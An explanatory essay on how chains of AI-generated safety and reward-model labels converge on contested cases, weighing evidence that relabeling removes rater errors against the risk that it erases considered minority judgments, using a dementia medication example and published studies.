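# When AI labels converge on a consensus: removal of noise or loss of values?

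## What does it mean for AI labels to converge, and what are the two explanations?

A label is a judgment attached to an item, such as "harmful" or "acceptable" for a chatbot's answer. Developers need very large numbers of labels to train safety classifiers, which screen users' messages and chatbots' replies, and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training to steer it toward higher-scoring ones. Human raters used to write most of these labels. Language models now write many of them, and a model trained on one batch often writes the next.

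In such a chain, labels on contested cases tend to converge, so items that once split human raters end up with a single answer. One explanation is that the process removes rater mistakes, and the other is that it removes genuine ambiguity and defensible minority judgments. Both predict the same finished dataset, which is a large part of why the argument is hard to settle.

### From ten ratings to one label

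Suppose a user writes that his father, who has dementia, keeps spitting out his blood-pressure tablets, and asks about crushing them into his father's food. The chatbot replies that only some tablets are safe to crush, suggests checking with a pharmacist, and explains how to mix them in. Of the ten raters who read the answer, seven label it "acceptable" and three label it "harmful". The item's label distribution is therefore 70 percent "acceptable" and 30 percent "harmful".

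*Learning from Disagreement*, a survey by Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), describes several ways to collect such ratings. A project can appoint one expert, which works only for smaller datasets and introduces that person's biases into the data. It can pay two or three experts per item and add an adjudication step that produces one "gold label". Or it can hire a crowd, usually of non-experts, who work faster and for a fraction of the cost.

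Projects then combine the crowd's labels for each item into one. Most take a majority vote or fit a statistical model that estimates the true label from the noisy ratings, an approach that goes back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. Some drop the items with low agreement instead. For the tablets, a vote yields "acceptable" and a strict filter deletes the item, so neither result shows that three raters objected. The consensus label is the one that remains after voting, averaging or relabeling.

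All this assumes that each item has one correct label and that disagreement merely hides it. Uma and colleagues call that an idealization at best, even for tasks that look objective. When Plank and others studied part-of-speech tagging in 2014, annotators disagreed systematically over whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective. Experts disagreed on the same cases as non-experts, and longer guidelines did not resolve the hard cases. A year later, Aroyo and Welty argued that "disagreement is signal, not noise". Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, called plausible differences "human label variation" and distinguished them from errors such as lapses of attention. She still accepts a single label for some tasks. It makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" but often does not for "Is this comment toxic?"

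Not all the figures in the survey favor the challengers, though. In one corpus, raters marked what pronouns and similar phrases refer to. They disagreed on 64.3 percent of items, but ambiguity accounted for only 12.6 percent of those. In another corpus, built for a related task, ambiguity accounted for 31 percent, so most of the disagreement in both had some other source. These are linguistic judgments, and there is no particular reason to expect the same proportions for moral ones.

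### How a model becomes the next labeler

A developer trains a model on consensus labels, uses it to label new items or revise the labels on old ones, and then trains another model on the result. Each labeling pass over a dataset is called a relabeling round, and each model trained on its predecessor's labels is called a generation.

The Qwen team at Alibaba went through most of these steps for the safety classifier in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The training set held over 1.19 million examples. Several versions of Qwen labeled the unlabeled ones, and the team combined their labels by vote, using a small set of human-labeled examples as the reference. The team then split the data in two, trained models on one half and used them to revise the labels on the other. Finally, it used the finished classifier as a reward signal for a Qwen chat model, so labels from one set of Qwen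 models influenced the training of another Qwen model.

The team tried to keep some of the ambiguity by training a strict and a lenient version of the classifier and marking items as "controversial" when their predictions conflicted. But the simpler of its two reward schemes gave an answer 1 if the classifier called it safe and 0 otherwise, so "controversial" and "unsafe" answers both earned 0, even though the dataset had labeled them differently.

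A newer safety classifier shows how easily a middle category can miss disagreement among people. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had the language model GLM-5.1 relabel about 1.92 million examples and compared the results with the original labels. They accepted examples without further checks when the two labels matched. When the labels differed, they ran GLM-5.1 three more times. If the results were unanimous, human experts reviewed the change, and the team removed the example if the experts rejected it. If the results were split, the team labeled the example "borderline".

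If the tablets example entered this pipeline with the majority label "acceptable" and GLM-5.1 gave the same label, it would pass without further checks, and the three objections would never come up. The "borderline" label marks examples where the model's output is inconsistent, which may not be the ones people disagree about. The final share of borderline examples, 5.51 percent, doesn't measure how much of the data is contested either, because the team balanced the dataset toward a ratio it had chosen in advance. Other pipelines filter more bluntly. For *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), one model wrote the risk labels, a more capable one screened out poor annotations, and the developers removed cases with mismatched labels.

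Something similar happens with reward models, whose training labels record which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran eight iterations in which they trained a reward model, looked for the kinds of pairs it got wrong, and had language models label more pairs like those, guided by human-labeled examples in the prompt. A later stage covered tens of millions of pairs without human annotation. One branch of the pipeline kept a pair unchanged if the best reward model so far preferred the same answer as the existing label, and sent only the mismatches to other language models for a decision.

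Anthropic has described the same practice. In January 2026 it wrote that its model Claude uses the company's statement of intended values to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses, which can be used to train future versions of Claude.

Such a chain can turn seven-to-three into ten-to-zero in four rounds. Suppose each model reproduces the share p of "acceptable" labels that it learned on cases like the tablets, and the developer draws three labels per case from it and keeps the majority. The next model then learns a share of 3p² − 2p³. Starting from 0.70, the share rises to 0.78, 0.88, 0.96 and then above 0.99. If asked ten times, the last model will most likely answer "acceptable" every time.

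Real chains are more complicated because each model also has a prior, the answer it tends to give before it sees its training labels. A prior can pull toward "harmful" as well. Still, the calculation doesn't include the reasons three people said "harmful".

### Two explanations of the same change

Suppose the three objections were slips, meaning labels the raters would withdraw on a second look because they had been inattentive, misread something or misunderstood the task. One rater hit the wrong button, another took the tablets for sedatives, and the third rated the son's request instead of the chatbot's reply. In that case careful raters would have agreed, and the seven-to-three split came from tired people doing piecework. A model trained on thousands of medication questions is unlikely to reproduce three unrelated mistakes, so its uniform "acceptable" matches what the raters meant.

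Some evidence supports this reading, besides a proof that relabeling helps under certain conditions. After the Qwen team's last correction pass, its mid-sized classifier gained on average between 0.47 and 1.10 points of F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The team attributed the gain to removing noisy annotations. When Liu and colleagues at Skywork took preference pairs that their curation had rejected, swapped the winner and the loser, and trained on them, scores rose at every stage.

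It is less clear how much this proves. The Qwen gains are small, and they were measured on benchmarks that accept one correct label per item. If those labels follow the majority, a classifier that had only learned to ignore minority judgments would also score higher. The Skywork results also give limited support to automatic cleaning by itself. In a controlled comparison, curation by language models alone added 0.1 points, which the team thought might be chance, while human curation added 2.3 points over the starting model.

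Now suppose the three raters meant their labels. They read the answer carefully and think that tricking a man into swallowing medicine he refuses wrongs him, even if he has dementia, and that a chatbot should not explain how to do it before a doctor has weighed in. They would say the same if asked again next week. This is an example of considered dissent, which is a minority label that its rater repeats and can defend with a reason relevant to the case. Many people who would crush the tablets can still take that reason seriously. If the three labels recorded this kind of dissent, a ten-to-zero result misreports the raters' judgments, and every later model learns to treat the question as one that was never in dispute.

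*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, argues that labeling practice treats disagreement as technical noise when it is information about people. It warns of a feedback loop in which models train on data that earlier versions of themselves validated, which closes the dataset to new or dissenting judgments. It adds that raters increasingly check a machine's label instead of writing their own, and that people are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree. The review bases these claims on existing literature and does not measure the loop by following models over several generations.

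Both explanations could apply within one dataset, or even to a single item. For example, the three objections to the tablets could each have a different origin.

### Why raters disagree

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement and match each with a different response. They looked for these causes in DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. To do this, they inferred each rater's unwritten rules from the labels alone.

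Operational failure, which means much the same as a slip, occurs when raters misunderstand the task or do it badly. DICES raters were asked to judge the chatbot's answers, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the chatbot had answered safely. Better training and quality control would fix this.

A policy is ambiguous when its labeling instructions allow more than one reading. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't make clear whether a teacher may quote it. In DICES, some raters objected when the chatbot responded to an ugly remark by changing the subject. The experts' gold label was "safe", but Oesterling and colleagues grant that the objectors had a point because the policy was unclear about whether deflecting was enough. In such cases, the developer should clarify the instructions.

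Oesterling and colleagues use "value pluralism" for value differences, the disagreement that remains when raters understand both the item and the instructions. It calls for deliberation about how to accommodate the differing views, and retraining the raters or rewording the policy won't accommodate them. In their example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and a chatbot responds warmly and then moves on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to see this as unsafe, and older raters were more likely to accept it. They do not claim that age causes the difference.

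A majority vote treats all three causes the same way, which they criticize because it leaves real ambiguity unaddressed while "potentially silencing minority perspectives". If the objections to the tablets came from one careless rater, one who read a rule against unsupervised medical advice strictly, and one who objected to the deception, a sensible team would discard the first label, rewrite the rule that led to the second, and discuss the third.

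Models also disagree with each other. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label items from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, every pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the items. So chains that start from different models might converge on different answers.

Oesterling and colleagues warn that ambiguity and pluralism can be hard to separate. One of their examples is a rule that outputs should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but anyone who makes it more precise has to decide whose understanding of freedom and equality counts. Their DICES examples present a chatbot that changes the subject once as a gap in the policy and once as a difference in values. In the tablets case, a team might "clarify" its instructions by ruling that hiding medicine in food is not a harm. The next raters would then agree, and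 the team would appear to have removed an ambiguity when it had actually decided the moral question.

Statistics can help with part of this. The framework in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits disagreement into components that come from the item, the rater, the labeling occasion and the relation between them, so that a team can judge whether a consensus label is appropriate. It shows the tension between consensus and pluralism in the data but leaves open which should take priority. Plank also lists separating errors from signal as an open challenge and adds that work on detecting annotation errors exists, but the field has largely overlooked it.

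## When does relabeling remove errors?

Relabeling removes errors when raters get most items right and make their mistakes independently of one another. The tablets answer would meet both conditions if its three "harmful" labels were slips. Researchers have worked out how voting, retraining and repeated retraining recover the right label in such cases, which gives developers good reason not to preserve every stray rating.

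### What a vote can do

Suppose each rater independently has a 70 percent chance of labeling an item correctly. Three raters are all right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two of them are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right about 78 percent of the time. With eleven raters, it is right about 92 percent of the time. The majority becomes more accurate even though the individual raters do not, because they make their mistakes on different items, and at least six of the eleven would have to mislabel the same item for the majority to be wrong.

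Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out when extra labels are worth paying for. If raters are right 90 percent of the time, a majority vote of three is already right 97 percent of the time, so eight more raters add little. If raters are only guessing, adding more doesn't help. If they are right less than half the time, voting makes the labels worse. When each rater is right 40 percent of the time, a vote of three is right 35 percent of the time and a vote of eleven 25 percent. Voting can also do worse than the best rater when raters differ in accuracy. A vote among three people who are right 60, 70 and 80 percent of the time is right 78.8 percent of the time.

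Sheng and colleagues also found that relabeling carefully chosen items generally works better than relabeling everything equally. Another label is more useful for an item with two conflicting labels than for one with a dozen identical labels, so it makes sense to spend the budget on more votes for contested items like the tablets.

The arithmetic would be the same, however, if no rater had made a mistake. Suppose 30 percent of a population sincerely objects to the tablets answer, and eleven raters are drawn from it at random. In 92 percent of such draws, most of the raters will say "acceptable." Voting recovers the majority view of the pool, but showing that this view is correct takes a separate argument. Sheng and colleagues assume that it is correct, in a model where every item has a true label and a rater is equally reliable on every item. They also point out that a vote discards information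 about uncertainty, and they describe an alternative that keeps a weighted copy of the item for each distinct label.

### How a model can beat the labels it learned from

Voting needs several labels per item, but a model can correct mistakes with only one, because it also learns from all the other items. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) proved this for a simplified setting in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*.

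Each item in their setting is a point described by a list of numbers, its features. The points belong to two classes that lie on opposite sides of a boundary, with a gap between them. Each label is flipped at random with the same probability p, below one half, and the model is trained on the resulting labels without access to the originals.

The model multiplies each point by its label, +1 or −1, and averages the results. A correctly labeled point moves the average in the direction from one class to the other, and a mislabeled point moves it back. If 40 labels in 100 are wrong, the correct labels still outnumber the wrong ones by 20, so the average moves in the right direction overall. Features unrelated to the class mostly cancel out as the data grow. The resulting direction is rough but usable, and the model labels any new point by which side of the boundary it falls on.

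The model then relabels its own training set. A point far from the boundary lands on the correct side even if its given label was wrong, because that label was only one of hundreds in the average. If relabeling reduces the number of wrong labels from 40 to 10 in every 100, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 80 instead of 20, so a model retrained on the new labels finds the boundary more accurately.

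Relabeling can help only if the first model is more accurate than the labels it learned from. The number of items needed for this grows with 1/(1 − 2p)², where p is the fraction of labels that are wrong, so training with 40 percent wrong labels takes roughly 25 times as many items as training with none. Das and colleagues prove that no training method can avoid this increase. They also prove that retraining improves accuracy when p is close enough to one half and the dataset size falls within a certain range.

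Retraining helps much more when the gap is wide. In an illustration with 300 training points, 50 features and 40 percent of labels flipped, retraining raised test accuracy from 89 to 97.67 percent when the gap was wide. When the gap was narrow, accuracy stayed at 68 percent, probably because more points were close enough to the boundary for the first model to get them wrong. These mistakes all come from the same misplaced boundary rather than from random flips, so a second model trained on them learns to misplace it too.

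Das and colleagues then tried a variant on real datasets, keeping only the items where the model's prediction matched the given label and retraining on those. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and source of errors | Given labels that were correct | Original model | Retrained on all its own labels | Retrained on matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photos in 100 categories), heavy artificial noise | 22 | 23.53 | 24.42 | 29.98 |
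| CIFAR-100, lighter artificial noise | 68 | 55.75 | 56.98 | 59.47 |
| AG News (articles on four topics), artificial noise | 36 | 69.21 | 75.63 | 80.95 |
| CIFAR-100N (the same photos with human mistakes) | not given | 55.47 | 56.88 | 57.68 |

Matching works as a filter because two independent mistakes rarely agree when there are many possible labels. In the heavily scrambled photo set, only 11 percent of the items passed, but 76 percent of those had the correct label. The filter is weaker for safety data, where there is often only one wrong answer. If two independent labelers are each right 70 percent of the time, their matching labels are right 84 percent of the time when the choice is between "acceptable" and "harmful". With a hundred labels and evenly scattered mistakes, that rises to more than 99 percent.

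The large gains in the table come from artificial noise, which the researchers added to study a privacy technique that deliberately scrambles labels. With real human mistakes, the gain was about two points. People who mislabel a photo probably confuse similar categories instead of picking one at random, and the proof doesn't cover errors that depend on the item. Relabeling everything can also make the labels worse. In the photo set with lighter noise, 68.1 percent of the given labels were correct, compared with 66.5 percent of the model's labels, although the retrained model still scored about a point higher on the test.

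YuFeng-XGuard used a similar filter on its risk labels. If the model predicted "acceptable" for the tablets answer, the filter would keep seven of the ten separate ratings and delete the other three, whether those three were mistakes or considered disagreement.

### Why a few rounds help and many rounds hurt

A developer can repeat relabeling through self-distillation, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model with the same architecture. These outputs are usually probabilities, such as 80 percent "acceptable". The student can then become the next teacher.

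Das and Sanghavi (2023) showed in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* that the more closely a student model follows its teacher, the less random label errors affect it, but the larger its bias, meaning a systematic departure from the true values. In their experiments, students trained only on the teacher's predictions gained nothing when the labels were clean and gained more as the share of corrupted labels rose. Relabeling therefore has little benefit for a dataset with few errors.

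Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, worked out what the repeated rounds do to a single item. With some simplifying assumptions, the model's output for an item after t rounds is a weighted mixture:

aᵗ × the item's own label + (bᵗ − aᵗ) × the average label of items in the same class + (1 − bᵗ) × an even split over all labels

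Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, and b is larger. The difference between them is greater when there are more items, and when items of the same class are much more alike than items of different classes. Round 1 is the original model.

Suppose an item in a two-label task has the wrong label, and 60 percent of the items in its class have the correct label. With illustrative values of 0.5 for a and 0.9 for b, the mixture changes as follows.

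| Round | Weight on the item's own label | Weight on the labels of similar items | Weight on an even split | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 29% |
| 2 | 25% | 56% | 19% | 43% |
| 5 | 3% | 56% | 41% | 54% |
| 20 | 0% | 12% | 88% | 51% |

Relabeling corrects a mistake because the item's own label loses its influence first, and the labels of similar items take over. It corrects mislabeled items once the share of correct labels in the class exceeds the share of any wrong label by more than 1/((b/a)ᵗ − 1). In the example, the margin is 0.2. The threshold is 0.207 after three rounds and 0.105 after four, so the correction happens in the fourth round.

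More rounds of relabeling push the threshold toward zero but never below it. If a wrong label is more common in the class than the correct one, averaging turns correct labels into wrong ones. Jeong and Chung's result requires the correct label to outnumber each wrong one, which is the same condition that makes voting work.

After many rounds, the influence of similar items also fades, and every output approaches an even split, whatever the item. This happens because the student copies probabilities, which flattens the labels. In the chain that took seven-to-three to ten-to-zero, the developer took a majority vote in every round, which sharpened them. In both cases, the final output no longer shows how the raters divided.

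On real data, the accuracy gains were modest and came early. When Jeong and Chung corrupted 80 percent of the labels in CIFAR-100, accuracy over four rounds was 42.74, 44.76, 44.88 and 45.25 percent. With 70 percent corrupted, it rose from 51.17 to 52.88 percent in the second round and then stayed about level. Four rounds were too few to show the collapse, which comes from the formula and their numerical calculations.

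They also tested an alternative that took the teacher's two most likely labels for each item and weighted them equally. With 80 percent corruption, one round of this reached 47.46 percent accuracy, better than four rounds of ordinary self-distillation. With 85 percent corruption it was almost four points better, but with 70 percent it had no advantage. So when labels are very noisy, keeping the second most likely label can improve accuracy, even if the developer only cares about accuracy.

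In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) make a stronger case for denoising, because their two classes overlap and even the best possible classifier gets some items wrong. With 40 percent of the labels flipped and plenty of data, a few rounds of relabeling brought the model almost to the accuracy it would have had with clean labels. With no labels flipped, one round improved accuracy by less than 0.4 points, so they concluded that most of the benefit comes from removing errors. On photos of cats and dogs with 40 percent of labels flipped, the gain was about 5 points for a medium-sized training set and almost nothing for the largest ones, where the first model was already good. Their main results use a technique from statistical physics that they don't consider a rigorous proof, but simulations matched the results.

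Takanami and colleagues also found two ways the process can fail. First, the useful signal peaks in the first few rounds while the uncertainty keeps growing, and under some conditions, relabeling indefinitely ends in random guessing, so they recommend stopping early. Second, when one label is more common than the other, the model's bias toward one answer can grow until it puts most items in a single class. They suggest preventing this by fixing the bias at its early value. If "acceptable" and "harmful" are unevenly represented in a safety dataset, this effect could produce uniform labels that a developer might mistake for agreement.

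### Language models that check human labels

A language model can also compare a human label with the item itself, so it could catch a slip on an item that has only one rating and no close neighbors in the dataset.

Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, tried this on subjective tasks, such as naming the emotions or moral concerns in online posts. They wanted to remove mistakes without removing differences of opinion, so they counted a label as reasonable if a person who would have chosen another one could still accept the reasoning that leads to it.

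The researchers put an item and its human label into the prompt as one of several worked examples, then asked the model to label the same item. The model could simply copy the answer. If it gave a different one, they treated the human label as suspect and replaced it with the model's. They expected a model to copy any label it found moderately plausible and to depart only from very implausible ones.

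The larger models mostly behaved this way. On a dataset of tweets, they copied the original labels far more often than random ones, and when they rejected a random label, their replacement tended to be closer to the original. They also accepted individual raters' labels at similar rates, even though the raters sometimes agreed little with each other.

Six colleagues then checked the results for the tweets. If the models' flags were unrelated to what people found unreasonable, a match as close as GPT-4's would occur about once in four million tries, and one as close as GPT-4o's about once in 3,400. The flags from GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B didn't reliably match the human judgments. People also preferred GPT-4's and GPT-4o's replacement labels to the original ones. When GPT-4 labeled the tweets from scratch, people showed no preference for its labels, which suggests that a model is more useful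 for flagging implausible labels than for writing all of them.

These probabilities show that the flags were related to human judgment, but they don't measure how many flags were right. The six colleagues were all male students aged 20 to 28, a narrow group for judging whether a reading of a stranger's emotions is reasonable.

Training on the corrected labels had a tiny effect. When Chochlakis and colleagues corrected both the training and test labels, F1 rose from 0.689 to 0.692 on the tweets and from 0.652 to 0.653 on a second emotion dataset. When they corrected only the training labels, F1 fell to 0.680 and 0.642. The original test labels may contain mistakes that lower a better classifier's score. Or the language model may have pushed both sets of labels toward the same preferences, which would make the test easier without making the labels more correct. F1 can't distinguish these explanations,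 and the same doubt applies to any benchmark that a developer cleans with the model that cleaned the training data.

Training on labels that the language model wrote from scratch did much worse, with scores of 0.613 and 0.427. This suggests that light correction works better than wholesale relabeling, at least on these tasks and with models weaker than current ones.

The models rejected aggregated labels more often than individual raters' labels in the moral dataset and in one of the emotion datasets. Combining several people's choices can produce a set of emotions or moral concerns that no single rater chose. If that happened here, aggregation added some of the errors that the models rejected, which complicates the case for consensus labels.

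The other finding concerns posts that contain reclaimed anti-LGBTQ slurs. Each post has two labels, one that assumes its author belongs to the group and one that assumes the author doesn't. The stronger models could learn either perspective from a few examples, but they did noticeably worse with the in-group labels. Chochlakis and colleagues urge great caution in sensitive settings and suggest that a project could show a flagged item to its rater again instead of always accepting the model's correction.

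### Four assumptions and the contested case

The gains from voting and retraining depend on four assumptions. Clear safety cases usually meet them, but contested ones often do not.

- Each item has one correct label. An answer with working instructions for making a nerve agent is harmful whoever rates it. A clear written policy also settles many less obvious items, provided that "correct" means only "what the policy says". The tablets answer doesn't meet the assumption if the objections express a value difference. If they come from policy ambiguity, it has no correct label until someone clarifies the rule.

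- Raters make their mistakes independently. A wrong button or a misread drug name meets this assumption. A misunderstanding that many raters share does not, as with the DICES raters who judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's answer, and adding more raters with the same misunderstanding would only make the wrong label look more secure. Considered dissent doesn't scatter at random either, because someone who objects to deceiving a patient will probably object to other answers that help deceive one. AI labelers with similar training may also err together.

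- Mistakes are in the minority. A vote cannot test this, because it counts whatever the majority says as correct. It is a safe assumption for obvious items and a doubtful one where the answer depends on who the raters are. If most raters are outsiders who read a reclaimed slur as abuse, they will outvote the few who recognize how the writer is using it. Close splits are a problem even when one answer really is correct. If each rater has a 51 percent chance of finding it, a majority of eleven will find it only about 53 percent of the time.

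- Similar items deserve the same label. Retraining and self-distillation both need this, and the similarity that counts is the one in the model's features. Suppose another user's father willingly takes his tablets but can't swallow them whole. The question about crushing them into food would look much like the original one, yet nobody is being deceived, so the objection from deception doesn't apply. A model that averages the two cases will tend to give both the label "acceptable". Contested judgments meet this assumption only when the model's features register the detail on which the judgment turns, which in this case is that the father keeps spitting the tablets out.

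## Where do the labels end up if relabeling continues?

The gains from relabeling come early, and too many rounds of self-distillation remove information from the labels. A developer may keep relabeling anyway, because every new model can label data for its successor. Cognitive scientists developed a theory of such chains to explain how languages change. They call the process iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous one, as children learn a language from adults who learned it the same way.

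*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes this process for learners who reason by the rules of probability. According to its abstract, information passed down a chain of such learners "will ultimately come to mirror the minds of the learners". For labels, this means a long chain of relabeling ends at the models' prior, whatever labels the first raters gave.

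### How a chain settles on its prior

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, here a probability for each possible answer, and revises it according to how well each answer would explain the evidence. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) gives the conditions for the result. All learners have the same prior and make the same assumptions about how an answer produces data. Each learner receives data from the previous one, revises its probabilities, picks an answer at random according to those probabilities, and produces data from that answer for the next learner.

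Suppose the prior gives "acceptable" a 90 percent chance for the tablets answer, and each generation passes on one label that matches its own belief 80 percent of the time. The first model's belief is "harmful", perhaps because its training data came from people who objected to deceiving the father.

Its successor will probably receive the label "harmful". Either the answer is harmful and the label is accurate (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08), or the answer is acceptable and the label is wrong (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). The second is more likely, so the successor settles on "acceptable" with probability 0.18/0.26, or 69 percent, even though the only label it received was "harmful". If it receives the label "acceptable" instead, that probability is 97 percent. The probability that the chain has switched to "acceptable" is 0.75 after one generation and 0.87 after two, and it levels off at 0.90.

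A chain that starts at "acceptable" ends in the same place. If 900 of 1,000 chains are at "acceptable" and 100 are at "harmful", about 75 switch in each direction every generation, so the split stays the same. With any other split, more chains switch in one direction than the other, which moves the split toward 90 to 10.

After three generations, a case like the tablets that started at "harmful" is only half a percentage point more likely to have that label than one that started at "acceptable", so the label has almost nothing to do with which items people objected to. This kind of loss is easy to miss because about 10 percent of the labels on such cases are still "harmful", which makes the dataset look as if it has kept some dissent.

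Passing on more labels slows the process but doesn't change where it ends. The table shows the probability that a chain starting at "harmful" has reached "acceptable", using the same prior and 80 percent reliability.

| Labels passed on per generation | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 10 | After 50 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 87% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 43% | 65% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
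| 10 | 7% | 13% | 50% | 88% | 90% |

Real pipelines pass on the equivalent of far more than one label per item, since a model also learns about an item from similar ones. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which applies the theory to language models trained on their predecessors' text, reports that its 50,000 passages per generation are enough to slow the amplification of bias but not to eliminate it. Three or four rounds of relabeling may therefore not bring the labels close to the endpoint, at least on items whose original labels were plentiful and consistent. Contested items usually have few original labels, and those labels disagree.

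The endpoint is more extreme if each generation commits to its best guess instead of picking at random. In the one-label example, the best guess is "acceptable" whichever label arrives, so the chain switches to "acceptable" in the first generation and never switches back. A 90 percent leaning toward that label therefore produces it 100 percent of the time. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a long chain of such learners ends with nearly all its confidence on one hypothesis, at a peak of the prior.

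### Better or worse than the first labels

This mathematics does not depend on which answer is right. If the objections to the tablets answer were mistakes, a chain that ends at 90 percent "acceptable" is more accurate than the raters, who chose that label 70 percent of the time. If "harmful" was the right label, the same chain has replaced a minority of correct judgments with a smaller number of correct labels produced by chance.

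A prior can also be right on average and still do damage. Suppose that of 1,000 medication answers, 900 are acceptable and 100 are harmful, and that human raters label 80 percent of each kind correctly. A chain whose models always choose the more likely label will eventually label all 1,000 "acceptable". Accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent, which counts as an improvement on a benchmark that measures only correct labels, but the number of harmful answers identified falls from 80 to zero.

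Ren and colleagues call the amplification of bias a "double-edged sword". It helps when a model slightly favors a good rule over a bad one. Sampled answers will still often come from the bad rule, and iterated learning removes most of these while keeping the answers varied. It does harm when the prior favors the wrong rule. Ren and colleagues also describe a harmful case with two good rules, where iterated learning loses the slightly less probable one even though nothing is wrong with it. Someone who thinks that crushing the tablets is acceptable and someone who thinks that the deception needs a doctor's approval could both be applying a good rule, and iterated learning would keep whichever rule the model already favored.

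Under this theory, the argument becomes one about the prior, so a developer would have to find out what that prior is and whether it should replace the raters' judgment.

### Do language models behave like this?

The first experiments were with people. Kalish and colleagues (2007) had each participant learn a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's responses. Over successive participants, the responses converged on the participants' own biases, as the theory predicts.

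Zhu and Griffiths used the same procedure to infer GPT-4's priors. In one task, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, put it in the next prompt, and repeated this for 12 rounds. They ran 100 chains per experiment. The answers stopped changing systematically after 1 to 11 rounds, depending on the task.

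Their coin task most closely resembles a divided panel of raters. GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and estimated how often the coin would land on heads, and its estimate set the chance of heads for the next ten flips. The chains started with coins that landed on heads 30, 50 or 70 percent of the time. By the end, most estimates were close to 0 or 100 percent. A chain of models with that prior would tend to turn an even split into near unanimity, and the winning side would depend partly on luck.

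GPT-4's priors looked much like those that earlier studies had found in people, although Zhu and Griffiths had to compare most of them by eye. This gives the denoising explanation some support, since a prior that resembles people's beliefs may be a reasonable guide to those beliefs. But the tasks were about coins, proteins and cake baking times, and the resemblance may not extend to moral questions. GPT-4's weights also stayed fixed during the experiment, while weights change in a relabeling chain. If each model in the chain starts from its predecessor's weights instead of a common starting point, the prior can change too.

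Ren and colleagues tested whether they could steer a chain by changing its prior. Their models inferred from a few examples which objects turn on a light, then wrote new examples for the next generation. The researchers named one object "screen" and added an irrelevant sentence to the instructions about turning off the screen after the experiment. The examples left the screen's role undetermined, but over the generations the models increasingly concluded that it did not turn on the light. The change was faster when the prompt created a stronger bias, and more complete when the examples provided weaker evidence against that bias.

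Both studies used chains in which one model, or close copies of it, filled every position. But developers often mix models, as Liu and colleagues at Skywork did. *Iterated Learning*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes what happens when learners have different biases as still an open question. Ren and colleagues expect the theory to hold at least partly for different models trained on similar text, since their priors should be similar.

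### What fresh human labels change

The labels eventually stop depending on the first raters' judgments because nobody adds information after the first generation. A developer can change this by collecting new labels in each round from people who haven't seen the model's answer.

Suppose careful people would call the tablets answer harmful, and each human label has an 80 percent chance of being "harmful". As before, each generation receives one label from the previous generation, but it now also receives some new human labels. The prior still assigns "acceptable" a probability of 90 percent.

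| Fresh human labels in each round | Probability of "harmful" in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 5 | 77% |

Extra labels from the previous model only delayed the outcome, but fresh human labels change it. They also help remove slips, for the same reason voting does.

Human labels don't automatically preserve a minority view, though. If instead 30 percent of people sincerely object to the answer and the developer adds labels from five randomly sampled people in each round, the long-run probability of "harmful" is 6 percent, which is lower than with no human labels. The learners treat one answer as right and contrary labels as noise, so a 30 percent minority counts as evidence that the majority is correct. To preserve the minority view, the developer would have to train the model to reproduce the label distribution.

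The results from Ren and colleagues agree with part of this. In the puzzle with the light, a chain without checks gradually lost the original evidence. After the last generation, the rule inferred by one version of GPT-3.5 correctly predicted an average of only 4.8 of the eight original examples. The average rose to 7.0 when the model checked its own rule against those examples in each generation, and to 7.7 when an outside program did the checking. The three conditions ranked in the same order for a newer version of GPT-3.5 and for Claude 3 Haiku.

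The outside check did not remove the bias about the screen. With the same GPT-3.5 version, 80 percent of checked chains ended with the screen set to "off", compared with 70 percent of unchecked ones. Ren and colleagues had chosen examples whose original evidence fit either conclusion. They treated the bias as beneficial in this test, but the check would not remove a harmful one either. A check against human labels constrains the chain only on the questions those labels answer. If the fresh labels cover stolen passwords and nerve agents but no cases of hidden medicine, the prior will determine how the tablets are labeled.

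Keeping old examples in the pool has mixed results. In another experiment by Ren and colleagues, models invented acronyms over several generations and were biased toward ones that spell common words. At most half of the 20 starting examples spelled common words. When each generation learned from a random selection of everything in the pool, including the starting examples, 60 to 96 percent of its output spelled common words. When the researchers showed each generation only uncommon acronyms, the share was 22 to 50 percent. So oversampling uncommon acronyms restrained the bias better than just keeping them in the pool. But the researchers knew which kind was at risk, and they acknowledge that some biases will stay hidden.

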